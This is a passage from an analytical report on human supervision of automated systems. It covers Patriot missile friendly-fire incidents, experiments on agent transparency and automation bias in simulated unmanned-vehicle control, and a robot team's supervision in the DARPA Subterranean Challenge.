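In the Tornado case, the computer misidentified a real object and a crew decided to fire. In the F/A-18 case, the screen showed an object where there was none, and the director ordered the launchers readied without intending to fire. Both were failures of state confirmation, but the second was also a failure of plan confirmation, because the director either did not know what the system would do once its launchers were ready or forgot under pressure. The standby arrangement had been a sensible way to make the fallback safer, but it also meant that a routine order to prepare had the same effect as an order to shoot.

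An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks the board's judgment was hindsight bias and that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

### Training and trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The board attributed the shootdowns of friendly aircraft mainly to three weaknesses. Mode 4 performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The links between air-defense systems were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone." Finally, Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust the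 software, an approach suited to a heavy missile attack.

The 2003 war involved only nine ballistic missile engagements but some 41,000 coalition flights, with about 60 Patriot units watching the sky. The board estimated that the units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone. It recommended fixing Mode 4, giving returning aircraft safe corridors and giving operators more control over major system actions.

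Hawley is less sure that more control would help. After the 1991 war, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them for less time. By 2003, training consisted largely of rote drills that certified people to join a crew rotation. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained to recognize generic threats, with little attention to the specific threat from Iraq or to false alarms. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew makes a supervised system fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is set to.

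Long quiet periods make this worse. An Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley says nobody can do it reliably. He had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 incidents later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

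After the shootdowns, the Army added oversight to the chain of decisions about firing, and instructors began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short, that soldiers left these jobs before becoming proficient, and that tests continued to produce similar incidents when events did not follow the script. He nonetheless supports heavy automation against a mass missile attack, in which people who insisted on approving every shot would be overwhelmed.

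His doubts make the technical remedies more attractive. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles might have kept the false symbol off the screen, and with a cockpit warning, the Tornado's crew would have known to use the procedure for a failed transponder. Neither remedy depends on someone staying alert for 24 hours. The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended such a warning for every kind of IFF failure, along with a live test between each aircraft and a control authority after takeoff. The test would show whether the transponder was responding, which a crew can't tell from the position of a switch.

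### Was the missile probable enough to fire at?

The action threshold from the cold store can be applied to the Tornado, here with invented numbers. Suppose that losing a friendly aircraft is a harm of 1, that a real anti-radiation missile would do a harm of 3, and that firing immediately always stops a real missile. If the only alternative is never to fire, the crew should shoot when the probability of a real missile exceeds 1/(3 + 1), or 0.25.

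Now suppose that in a month the battery's radar tracks one real anti-radiation missile and 10,000 descending friendly aircraft. The computer always recognizes the real missile and mislabels one aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. Even at that low error rate, it produces ten false alarms for every true one. The probability that a given alarm is true is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the crew should hold fire. To bring the probability above 0.25, the computer would have to mislabel fewer than three aircraft in 10,000.

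A crew could trust the same computer far more in the war its designers had in mind. If 100 real missiles came in among the same 10,000 aircraft, there would be 100 true alarms and ten false ones, and the probability that an alarm was a real missile would be 0.91. A crew that learned to trust the symbol for a heavy attack would be badly wrong to trust it as much when missiles are rare.

The crew could also wait before firing. Suppose it waits 20 seconds and then fires if the symbol remains. The delay lets one in ten real missiles through, which gives an expected loss of 0.3 when the target is a missile. If the target is a friendly aircraft, the symbol changes in time in 70% of cases, which reduces the expected loss by 0.7. Firing immediately is then better than waiting only if the probability of a real missile exceeds 0.7/(0.3 + 0.7), or 0.7. If the delay instead let half of all real missiles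 through, the expected loss from waiting would be 1.5 and the threshold would fall to about 0.32. Because time pressure increases the risk of waiting, a crew needs to know how much of its minute it can safely use.

A phone line to headquarters could also change the decision. If headquarters recognized 95% of friendly aircraft and never mistook a missile for one, the tracks it failed to recognize would include half a false alarm for every real missile, down from ten. The probability that such a track was a real missile would be about 0.67, up from 0.09. Firing would then be justified if the crew had to choose immediately, but waiting 20 seconds would still be slightly better.

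Nobody has published the real false-alarm rate. It cannot be calculated from the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles, because that ratio covers everything in the sky, and the crew needed to know how many alarms were true. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of them against friendly aircraft. Together with the Defense Science Board's figures, this means that nine of the ten targets crews engaged as "ballistic missiles" were real missiles. The only target engaged as an "anti-radiation missile" was the Tornado. These figures leave out false alarms on which crews held fire, and a single engagement is very weak evidence of a rate. Still, they suggest that a crew could have had good reason to trust the ballistic-missile symbol and much less reason to trust the anti-radiation-missile symbol on the same screen.

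### The case for the crews

The official inquiries largely cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense," within existing procedures and rules. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defense rules and that the shootdown had no single cause.

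This is a strong defense of the people involved. They believed that a missile was about to hit them, and they could not calculate a false-alarm rate within a minute. They may also have valued their own survival more highly than in the example. If the harm from a real missile is 10 instead of 3, the threshold for firing falls to 1/11, which equals the probability that the alarm is true, and a crew forced to choose at once could reasonably fire or hold fire.

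The crew's compliance with the rules of engagement shows that they did what the Army asked of them, but it is a weaker defense of the rules themselves. The Royal Air Force board listed the rules among the contributory factors because they were not robust enough to prevent the computer from misclassifying a friendly aircraft and the crew from then firing on it. Whether the Army asked for the right thing depends on the threshold, which the people who wrote the criteria and the training had months to consider.

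### What US policy asks of operators and displays

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2012 text, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A Patriot in automatic mode fits that definition, even though an operator can stop it. The text also lists causes of unintended engagements, including degraded communications and poor interaction between people and machines, both of which contributed to the 2003 shootdowns.

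The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Garamone (2023) reports that the directive still requires commanders and operators to use these weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires realistic testing. Its brief requirements for displays are that trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

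Those demands address the F/A-18 case fairly directly, since a clear display would have shown that "ready" meant "fire." They help less with the Tornado case, because the crew that shot it down could understand their screen but needed to know how often its missile symbol was wrong. Hawley is skeptical of such requirements in general. Air-defense systems had already operated for about 20 years under a rule of "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined, and in his experience officials required little more than a person sitting at the controls.

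The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. That deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 version appears to be the latest one made public. In a June letter to the Pentagon, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis.

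Other military guidance is moving toward the arrangement that Patriot's automatic mode already uses. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that anticipates AI initiating actions while people monitor them. In current practice, a person initiates them. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

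In June 2026 the Pentagon also announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. Richard and colleagues, who cite it as a reason to examine how militaries test such agents, argue that supervision becomes harder when agents are opaque, adapt over time and delegate work to one another, because the operator understands less of what is happening and has less time to intervene. They do not assess whether operators can supervise these systems well enough, which would require experiments with people.

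They also point out that operators can learn how far to rely on a system only if its level of performance is known. Patriot's software used fixed criteria, so the Army could in principle have measured how often it misclassified aircraft as missiles and taught crews the result. An agent that retains memory may behave differently from one week to the next, so a false-alarm rate measured before deployment may no longer apply when a commander needs it.

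## Choosing among an agent's plans: experiments with simulated unmanned vehicles

A Patriot crew had to accept or reject a single classification. Other agents give their supervisor a choice of plans, and psychologists have used simulated drones, boats and ground vehicles to test how well people choose among them. In an experiment, unlike in an accident, the researchers know on every trial whether the agent was right. So they can measure how often people accept a good plan and reject a bad one, and whether a fuller explanation changes either rate.

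### A recommended plan and a back-up

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked participants to run missions with a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a back-up, and the participant chose one. Plan B was better in three of every eight missions because of information the agent lacked, such as the commander's intent or a piece of intelligence. Participants received four messages before each mission, two of which mattered. They had to supply the missing information, much as Patriot crews were supposed to know where friendly aircraft should be.

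The experiment varied the agent's transparency, meaning how much of its goals, reasoning, predictions or uncertainty the supervisor could see. The levels came from the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The model applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the agent. Level 1 covers what the agent is trying to do, level 2 why, and level 3 what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and any uncertainty. Chen and colleagues did not think a supervisor always needs all three levels, since one in a hurry might need only the proposed action and the predicted result.

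*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes the three displays that Mercado and colleagues used. The first showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, as text and as a diagram whose wedges showed how the agent weighed factors such as speed and coverage. The third also stated uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed. Every participant did eight missions with each display.

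The first two columns of figures below come from Bhaskara's review. The other two follow from those figures and the agent's record of five correct recommendations out of eight.

| Display | Accepted plan A when it was right | Rejected plan A when it was wrong | Right choices per 8 missions | Share of accepted recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% | 5.5 | 74% |
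| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 | 81% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 | 89% |

A participant who accepted every recommendation would have been right five times in eight. Participants shown the plan alone did only slightly better. The agent's reasons helped them both accept good plans and reject bad ones, while the uncertainty information mainly helped them reject bad ones.

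These participants did better than the fault-tree experiments might lead one to expect, given that people can also overlook what an agent's list of reasons leaves out. They had just received a message containing the missing consideration, so they only had to notice that the agent's plan did not fit the message, rather than think of the consideration themselves.

The extra information did not slow decisions or increase workload. Participants trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, but their trust in its analysis of information did not change.

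Follow-up studies had more mixed results. In 2016 Stowers and colleagues gave participants a similar choice between two plans and showed the agent's predictions separately from its uncertainty. Bhaskara reports that the fullest display produced the most correct acceptances but the lowest usability ratings, and that the researchers did not say whether either difference was statistically significant. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies of displays built on the model, found that trust stopped rising once the displays included uncertainty.

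Another 2016 study, by Selkowitz and colleagues, tested situation awareness directly by pausing a simulation of a robot that accompanies soldiers and asking participants about it. Displaying predictions helped participants understand the robot's reasoning and anticipate results. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores no longer differed reliably from those of participants with simpler displays. This was the only one of the five studies in Bhaskara's review that measured situation awareness, although the model is meant to improve it.

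### When the best plan is not on the screen

Participants in the plan A and plan B experiments had to order one of the two plans, and plan B was right whenever plan A was wrong. A participant who noticed a flaw in plan A could therefore choose correctly without examining plan B.

The experiments therefore measured how well people choose from a complete set of options, and could not show whether they would notice an incomplete one. If both plans had been bad in some missions, rejecting plan A, which the experiments counted as a success, would have led to another bad plan. A better test would include missions with no good plan and a button for asking the agent for more plans. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, mentions that some studies recorded whether people explored alternatives, which is closer to what a supervisor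 needs to do.

A supervisor can also get different plans by changing the planner's goal. Automated planners usually rank plans with an objective function, a formula that scores each plan. Suppose a planner rates three patrol plans from 0 to 10 on speed and fuel economy and shows the supervisor the best two.

| Plan | Speed | Fuel economy | Score if speed counts 80% | Score if both count 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
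| Coast road | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Valley | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Ridge | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

When speed is weighted at 80%, the screen shows only the coast road and the valley. If the commander wants to send the vehicles out again that evening, fuel matters more and the ridge is the best plan, but the supervisor never sees it and would not learn of it from an explanation of why the coast road is better than the valley.

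In an MIT experiment published in 2012, Andrew Clare, Mary Cummings and colleagues let operators of several simulated unmanned vehicles change the planner's objectives during a mission. Some could choose one objective at a time, and others could choose any combination, which the planner weighted equally. Operators who could combine objectives rated their own performance and confidence highest. They also had better situation awareness and more spare mental capacity, and they changed the objectives less often than those limited to one at a time. Mission performance did not differ significantly.

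That last result makes it hard to argue that the new plans were better. The experiment better supports the idea that setting the objectives helps a supervisor understand why the planner offers the plans it does. However, new weights only reorder the plans by qualities the planner already measures. If a bridge on the ridge has collapsed and the planner has no data on bridges, it will treat the ridge as passable whatever the weights.

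To correct a flaw in an agent's plan, the supervisor has to be able to change the plan itself. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes IMPACT, a US Air Force research platform on which one operator manages several unmanned vehicles. The operator can change any part of a plan at any time, and the software reassigns vehicles to keep to the operator's intent. This gives the operator much more freedom than a choice between two plans, but it helps only if the operator knows about the flaw.

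### Detours for a convoy

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, gave supervisors more to do at once. Participants guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats, answering questions from their commander and deciding whether to accept detours suggested by an agent called RoboLeader. Icons on a map marked possible hazards along the planned route, and messages from command reported whether each hazard was real or had cleared. RoboLeader suggested 18 detours over three missions, and participants should have rejected six of them.

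In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the planned route but nothing about the detour. Sixty people completed the experiment, and the researchers excused three others who fell asleep. Each of three groups of 20 read a different kind of message. The first group read only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. The second also read the reason, such as dense fog. The third also read the reason and how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the information.

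People who were shown no reason accepted an average of 3.25 of the six bad detours, about what chance would produce. Those who were shown the reason accepted 1.14, but those who were also shown the age of the information accepted 2.65, so one extra line of text removed most of the benefit. Fifteen of the 17 people who accepted no bad detours had seen reasons, compared with two of the eight who accepted all six.

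A reason probably helped because participants could check it against their other messages. "Dense fog" is easy to reject if command has just reported that the fog has lifted. The age of the report was harder to use. Fog reported six hours ago may be gone, but participants were not told how long fog lasts, so the age raised a doubt they could not settle. Accepting the suggestion ended the doubt with no further work, and Wright and colleagues argue that such ambiguity encourages complacency, which they measured as automation bias.

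People who saw the age of the report seem to have thought about RoboLeader's wrong suggestions and accepted them anyway. They took an average of 7.9 seconds to accept one, about as long as people who saw no reason (8.0 seconds) and, if anything, longer than people who saw the reason alone (6.1 seconds). They also gave RoboLeader the highest trust ratings of the three groups, while the group that caught the most errors gave the lowest.

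"Complacency" may be too harsh a word for some of these decisions. The researchers had told participants that each detour was at least as safe as the original route. Staying on that route could be disastrous if the hazard was still there. The loss from wrongly accepting a detour was small by comparison, so the action threshold was low, and a cautious person might accept a detour that was probably unnecessary. This cannot explain the differences between the groups, however, because all three received the same instruction.

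In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on both routes. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), a dissertation on the same two experiments, compares the results. With more information about the routes, people rejected more suggestions whichever message they read. RoboLeader's reasons now had little effect on wrong acceptances, and differences between individuals mattered more. Including the age of the report again lowered performance, and this time people also decided faster, which fits complacency better than the first experiment's results did.

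Among people who saw the agent's reason but not its age, the extra route information made no difference to complacent behavior, trust or situation awareness. Route information and the agent's reasons therefore seem to be partial substitutes, so a supervisor who can compare the routes on a map needs the agent's explanation less. Supervisors without that ability to compare routes should get an explanation that is easy to check against other information.

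### When the explanation contains the mistake

In the experiments described so far, the agent made mistakes because it lacked information. Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia instead studied an agent that made mistakes in its own calculations, which it displayed.

Participants choose between two unmanned vehicles, each scored on how soon it would reach a search area, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Lower scores are better, and each mission gives the three scores different weights. Map symbols show conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's scores if they lie on its path. An aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as plan A and leaves the other as plan B.

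Suppose time has nearly all the weight in choosing a vehicle. A drone would take 12 minutes and a boat 14, but rain on the drone's path adds five minutes, so the boat is better. A Recommender that overlooks the rain will propose the drone. The simpler display shows the participant the recommendation and how the Recommender weighted the three qualities. The fuller display adds a bar chart of the Recommender's calculations. The drone's bar stands at 12 with no rain symbol above it, and a green border marks the drone as the better choice.

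Comparing the chart with the map reveals the mistake, but the chart alone seems to support the wrong vehicle. Participants also could not reject a plan at the first mistake they found, because some correct recommendations contained errors too small to change the answer.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students each complete 200 of these missions, 100 with each display. The Recommender was right 75% of the time, and participants had 25 seconds to decide. With the fuller display, they distinguished good advice from bad more accurately overall, made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and trusted the Recommender more. All of the gain in accuracy came from accepting more good advice. They rejected bad advice no more often with the fuller display, and were more inclined to agree with the Recommender.

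### What stated confidence is worth

The same experiment tested whether showing the aid's confidence helps. About half the participants saw each recommendation labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident." Participants learned in training that the labels meant 90% and 60%.

The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although participants did pay attention to them. When the aid was only somewhat confident, participants took longer and rejected more bad advice, but also more good advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to check the bar chart just when they needed it, making the labels more useful with the fuller display, but they found no sign of this.

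The result is less surprising given that, with two options, plan A is still the better choice when the aid is 60% likely to be right. Someone who relied on the label alone should therefore accept every recommendation, and would be right 75% of the time, the same as without labels. The label could help only by prompting a check that caught some of the errors.

In a 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft, McGuirl and Sarter found that confidence information reduced overreliance on an aid. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. If there were two options and both confidence levels were equally common, a supervisor who followed the aid when its confidence was high and chose the other option when it was low would be right 82% of the time, compared with 57% for always following it. Stated confidence is most useful when it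 can shift the supervisor's estimate of whether the aid is right by enough to change the decision, which it could not do in the Australian experiment.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence estimates in a study of an aid that advised people which way to turn a ship to avoid a collision. Students who learned beforehand which criteria the aid used did follow its advice more often and steer more safely than participants in an earlier study. But the researchers had also changed the aid to take the collision regulations into account, so the improvement may have come partly from advice that made more sense to people who had just learned those regulations.

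### Information without advice, and advice on request

If seeing a recommendation inclines people to agree with it, perhaps the agent should show only its analysis. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students. Each completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw only the basic display, another also saw the scores, and a third also saw the scores and how the system had calculated them.

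Without recommendations, participants were better at judging whether the system's information was accurate, which suggests that they examined it more closely. But they chose the right vehicle less often and took longer. The additional information made their choices significantly more accurate only when a recommendation came with it. For a supervisor whose main task is to catch a faulty agent, judging the information accurately may still matter more than choosing the right vehicle quickly.

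Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let people choose how much to see. They reasoned that someone who asks for an explanation is more likely to read it. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants could use the simple display or switch to the fuller one. They chose the fuller one on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it took no extra time to load. Individual participants ranged from never choosing it to always choosing it.

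In the first experiment, people mostly asked for more when they expected a mission to be hard. They rated the difficulty of those missions 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for the rest. A larger possible loss from their bonus payment made no difference. Having the choice did not improve accuracy in either experiment.

Supervisors can make good use of optional explanations only if they know when they need help. A mission with a few simple numbers looks easy even if the Recommender has left one of them out, so a supervisor who asks for explanations only on hard missions may miss the explanation that would have exposed the error.

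### Why the findings conflict

The studies fairly consistently find that reasons help people accept good advice, or at least do no harm, but their results conflict on whether reasons help people reject bad advice.

| Experiment | How often the agent was right | Effect of reasons on accepting good advice | Effect of reasons on rejecting bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A and plan B | 63% | Improved | Improved, and more so with uncertainty |
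| Convoy, hazards shown on one route | 67% | No change | Improved, but much less with the age of the report |
| Recommender, with and without confidence labels | 75% | Improved | No change |
| Recommender, choice of display | 80% | Improved | No change |

Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments and found the same pattern as in the Recommender results: more correct acceptances, a stronger tendency to agree and no reliable change in correct rejections. A 2021 study by Bhaskara and others even found that transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice.

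One explanation is that people examine reasons more closely when the agent is often wrong. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an experiment with 193 participants by the same group, supports this. It varied the aid's reliability in the Recommender task. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that a fuller display helped people reject bad advice from the less reliable aid but not from the more reliable one.

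It may also matter whether the mistake is inside or outside the displayed explanation. In the plan A and plan B experiment, the displayed reasons were always accurate, and the objection to a bad plan came in a separate message. The Recommender's reasons could be wrong, and a wrong bar looks just like a right one. Checking a plan against its own explanation is much like asking the cold-store robot a second time whether the door is shut. An experiment that kept the agent's reliability fixed and moved the mistake from outside the display to inside it would show how much this matters.

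The word "uncertainty" also covers several kinds of information. A statement that fog might affect speed gives the supervisor something to check. "Somewhat confident" gives a probability but does not say where the problem is. The age of a report gives neither a probability nor the source of a problem. It is unsurprising that the first kind helped people catch errors in one experiment, while the other two did not reliably help.

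Practice may explain some of the remaining differences. In the second of the 2025 experiments on choosing a display, the fuller display improved accuracy in the last block of missions but not in the first, so a short experiment can miss a benefit that appears once people have learned to read the chart.

### Students, small bonuses and frequent mistakes

Most participants in the Recommender and convoy studies were university students taking part for course credit or small payments. The largest possible bonus in the Recommender studies was 30 Australian dollars. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that studies of experts in more realistic tasks, including navigating ships and running nuclear plants, have generally also found that transparency helps. The direction of the effect may therefore carry over to real work better than its size. It is harder to say the same of findings about risk, because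 losing part of a bonus is much less serious than sending a vehicle into an ambush.

Students in the Recommender experiments also learned after every mission whether they and the aid had been right, so they could work out within an hour how far to trust the aid. Few supervisors get such prompt and complete feedback. The tasks also had none of the interruptions of real vehicle control. The convoy experiments were more realistic in that respect, because participants had to watch for threats and answer messages at the same time.

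The agents' high error rates are another limit of these experiments. An agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight gives researchers mistakes to study, but few organizations would use it. Suppose an agent is wrong only once in 100 missions, and supervisors perform as well as participants did with the fullest display in the plan A and plan B experiment. Over 1,000 missions, they would catch eight of the ten bad plans but also reject 109 of the 990 good ones.

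Checking would then be worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan did more than about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That could easily be true of a plan to fire on an aircraft, but is unlikely for a plan that sends a drone by a slightly slower route. Even this estimate may overstate how well supervisors would do, because people who see one mistake in 100 missions are unlikely to stay as alert as those who see three in eight.

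## One supervisor and a team of robots underground: the DARPA Subterranean Challenge

The vehicles in those experiments were simulated. In the Subterranean Challenge, one person supervised several real robots at once, which could fall over, get stuck or lose radio contact. DARPA, a US defense research agency, ran the contest to speed up the development of robots that can search places too dangerous for rescuers, such as collapsed mines. The final took place in September 2021 in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, on a course of tunnels, urban structures and caves.

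### The rules

DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) gave each team 60 minutes to find 40 objects of ten types, including simulated survivors, phones, backpacks, air vents and pockets of gas. Teams knew the total but not how many there were of each type. A report scored one point if it named the right type and gave a position within five meters of the object. DARPA's computer replied within about a second. A team could correct a failed report and try again, but it could send only 45 reports in all, including any that repeated an object that had already scored. DARPA set the limit to discourage false reports.

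The supervisor sat at the entrance and was the only person who could command the robots by radio or look at the maps and pictures they sent back. Up to four teammates could launch and repair robots and talk freely to the supervisor, but they could not see data from the course, so they could not offer a second opinion on a blurry picture. A parallel contest in simulation allowed no human supervisor.

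Eight teams competed with real robots. CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 scored 23 points each, MARBLE 18, Explorer 17, CoSTAR 13, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB 7, and Coordinated Robotics and Robotika 2 each. CERBERUS won the tiebreak and $2 million because it had scored its last point earlier.

### What the MARBLE supervisor saw

MARBLE, a team from the University of Colorado Boulder, sent in two four-legged robots and two wheeled ones. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes the supervisor's screen and traces what happened to each report.

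The screen combined the robots' maps into one and showed each robot's position and status, such as "Exploring." It also showed each robot's goal and planned path, so the supervisor could confirm the plan before the robot reached the goal. When a robot detected an object, the supervisor received the object's type and position, the software's confidence and, for visible objects, a picture. The supervisor could send this report to DARPA, with or without corrections, or ignore it. The supervisor could also give a robot a new destination, order it home or drive it with a joystick.

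During the event, the team noticed that it had spare radio capacity and added a live view from the four-legged robots, at one picture per second. This gave the supervisor a partly independent check on the robots' detection software. Five of MARBLE's 18 points came from objects that the software had missed and the supervisor spotted in these pictures. Eleven came directly from the robots' reports, and two came from reports in which the supervisor had corrected the object's position.

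Reported positions were less reliable for objects that the robots could not detect by sight. The robots found phones and glowing cubes by Bluetooth and gas with a carbon dioxide sensor, and the software recorded the robot's own position at the time, which could be well away from the object. MARBLE sent DARPA 34 reports, of which 18 scored, five were false and 11 were too far from the object. All 11 were for phones, cubes or gas.

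### When a robot leaves radio range

Every second, each of MARBLE's robots broadcast a new message with its latest position and goal and a list of everything it had found so far. A supervisor who missed a hundred messages could therefore recover all the reports from the next one. Robots also passed on each other's messages, so a robot near the entrance could relay reports from one deeper in.

A robot's last message before losing contact gave the supervisor its estimated position, where it was heading and what it had found. The supervisor could not tell from that message whether the robot was still upright a minute later, and even the estimated position could be wrong. About 40 minutes into the run, a MARBLE robot slipped on a rock and fell, then lost track of where it was and added a long, winding, nonexistent corridor to the map.

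Spacecraft controllers can calculate how long a signal will take, but a supervisor at the mouth of a cave has to judge whether a robot's silence is normal, which depends on what the robot is programmed to do when it loses contact. By default, a CERBERUS robot retraced its path until it reconnected. The supervisor could instead give it a time budget for exploring out of range, which varied from 5 to 13 minutes in the final, and the return trip could take as long again. A robot with a ten-minute budget could thus be silent for 20 minutes with nothing wrong. For that robot, 12 minutes of silence was almost no evidence of trouble, but 25 minutes was strong evidence.

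A MARBLE robot headed back when it had three unreported objects, or five minutes after finding the first. An object counted as unreported until its picture had also arrived, so that the supervisor would receive the evidence as well as the robot's conclusion. A robot that had found nothing had less reason to return, which made a lack of contact harder to interpret.

Neither fallback guaranteed that a robot would return. DARPA had put moving obstacles on the course, and one of them blocked a CERBERUS robot. The robot tried to retrace its steps but stayed stuck for the rest of the run, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022).

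When robots reconnected, they often delivered reports of objects that other robots had already found. MARBLE's computer merged reports of the same type within three meters of each other and used their average position. This helped the supervisor avoid wasting submissions on duplicates, but it could not match two reports of one phone that were 15 meters apart. Merging can also hide an object. MARBLE never scored a second pocket of gas near the first. The robots' own software treated gas readings within ten meters of each other as one source, so a robot would have dismissed any reading from the second pocket as a repeat.

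Agreement between robots could also mislead the supervisor. Two robots reported gas in nearly the same place, and the supervisor became more confident after the second report. MARBLE used three reports there, and none scored. Biggie and colleagues suspect that a real source of carbon dioxide nearby, not one of DARPA's objects, set off the sensors. If so, both sensors correctly detected gas, and a second reading could not reveal that the supervisor had misidentified its source.

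### Spending a limited number of reports

If a team could send unlimited reports, a wrong one would waste only a few seconds, so the action threshold would be close to zero and the supervisor should report almost anything. A cap raises the threshold because each report sent leaves one fewer for other objects.

Suppose a supervisor near the end of a run has three reports left and six candidates.

| Candidate | Evidence | Probability of scoring |
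|---|---|---|
| Drill | Clear picture | 0.9 |
| Backpack | Picture, partly hidden | 0.7 |
| Phone | Bluetooth signal in a corridor | 0.5 |
| Helmet | Blurred picture | 0.4 |
| Gas | One high reading | 0.2 |
| Vent | Pale shape on a white wall | 0.1 |

With six reports, she should send all six candidates and expect 2.8 points. With three, she should send the drill, the backpack and the phone and expect 2.1. The threshold is then between 0.4 and 0.5, so she should leave out the helmet, although it would be worth sending if reports were unlimited. With two reports, the threshold rises above 0.5 and she should leave out the phone too.

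More generally, let *V* be the points she could expect from the best other use of a report. Sending a correct report gains 1 − *V*, and sending a wrong one loses *V*. The formula for the action threshold then gives *V*/((1 − *V*) + *V*), which equals *V*.

The best other use of a report may be for an object that nobody has found yet. Suppose the supervisor has one report left and the phone is the only object she can send. A robot is out of range, and there is a 60% chance that it will return in time with an object that is 90% likely to score. Sending the phone now gives an expected 0.5 points. Waiting gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, because she can still send the phone if the robot doesn't return. She should wait, as long as she leaves enough time to send the phone.

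A failed report is also partly useful, because DARPA replies quickly. Suppose the phone has a 50% chance of being in the corridor, a 30% chance of being in the next room and a 20% chance of being somewhere else. If a report for the corridor fails, the chance that the phone is in the room rises to 60% (0.3/0.5), and reporting it there becomes a better choice than reporting the helmet. MARBLE's supervisor did something similar with a cube. Two robots had reported it about ten meters from its true position, and after both reports failed, the supervisor used them to choose a new position, which was less than two meters off and scored. With another cube, a robot's report missed by 8 meters, and the supervisor's two attempts to correct it missed by 12 and then 20 meters.

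Earlier rounds had allowed 40 reports for 20 objects. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes the final's limit of 45 reports for 40 objects as a significant incentive to avoid spurious detections. The limit mattered to CERBERUS, which used all 45. MARBLE had 11 reports left over, so by the end its supervisor should have been willing to submit almost any detection. The supervisor had discarded one robot's report of a vent as false because the picture did not show one. A real vent was about four meters from the reported position, so the report might have scored.

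### What the supervisors ran out of

MARBLE's robots sent more information than the supervisor could attend to. The team failed to score 22 objects. Fifteen were in places its robots never reached, and one was the cube that the supervisor could not locate. Robots passed near the other six, but MARBLE did not report them to DARPA. For three of those six, the evidence had reached the supervisor's computer. The supervisor was too busy to look through the pictures of a vent and a helmet. A robot also reported another vent, placing it 1.2 meters from its true position, but the supervisor never noticed the message. Biggie and colleagues blame workload and, for the unnoticed message, a poorly designed notification.

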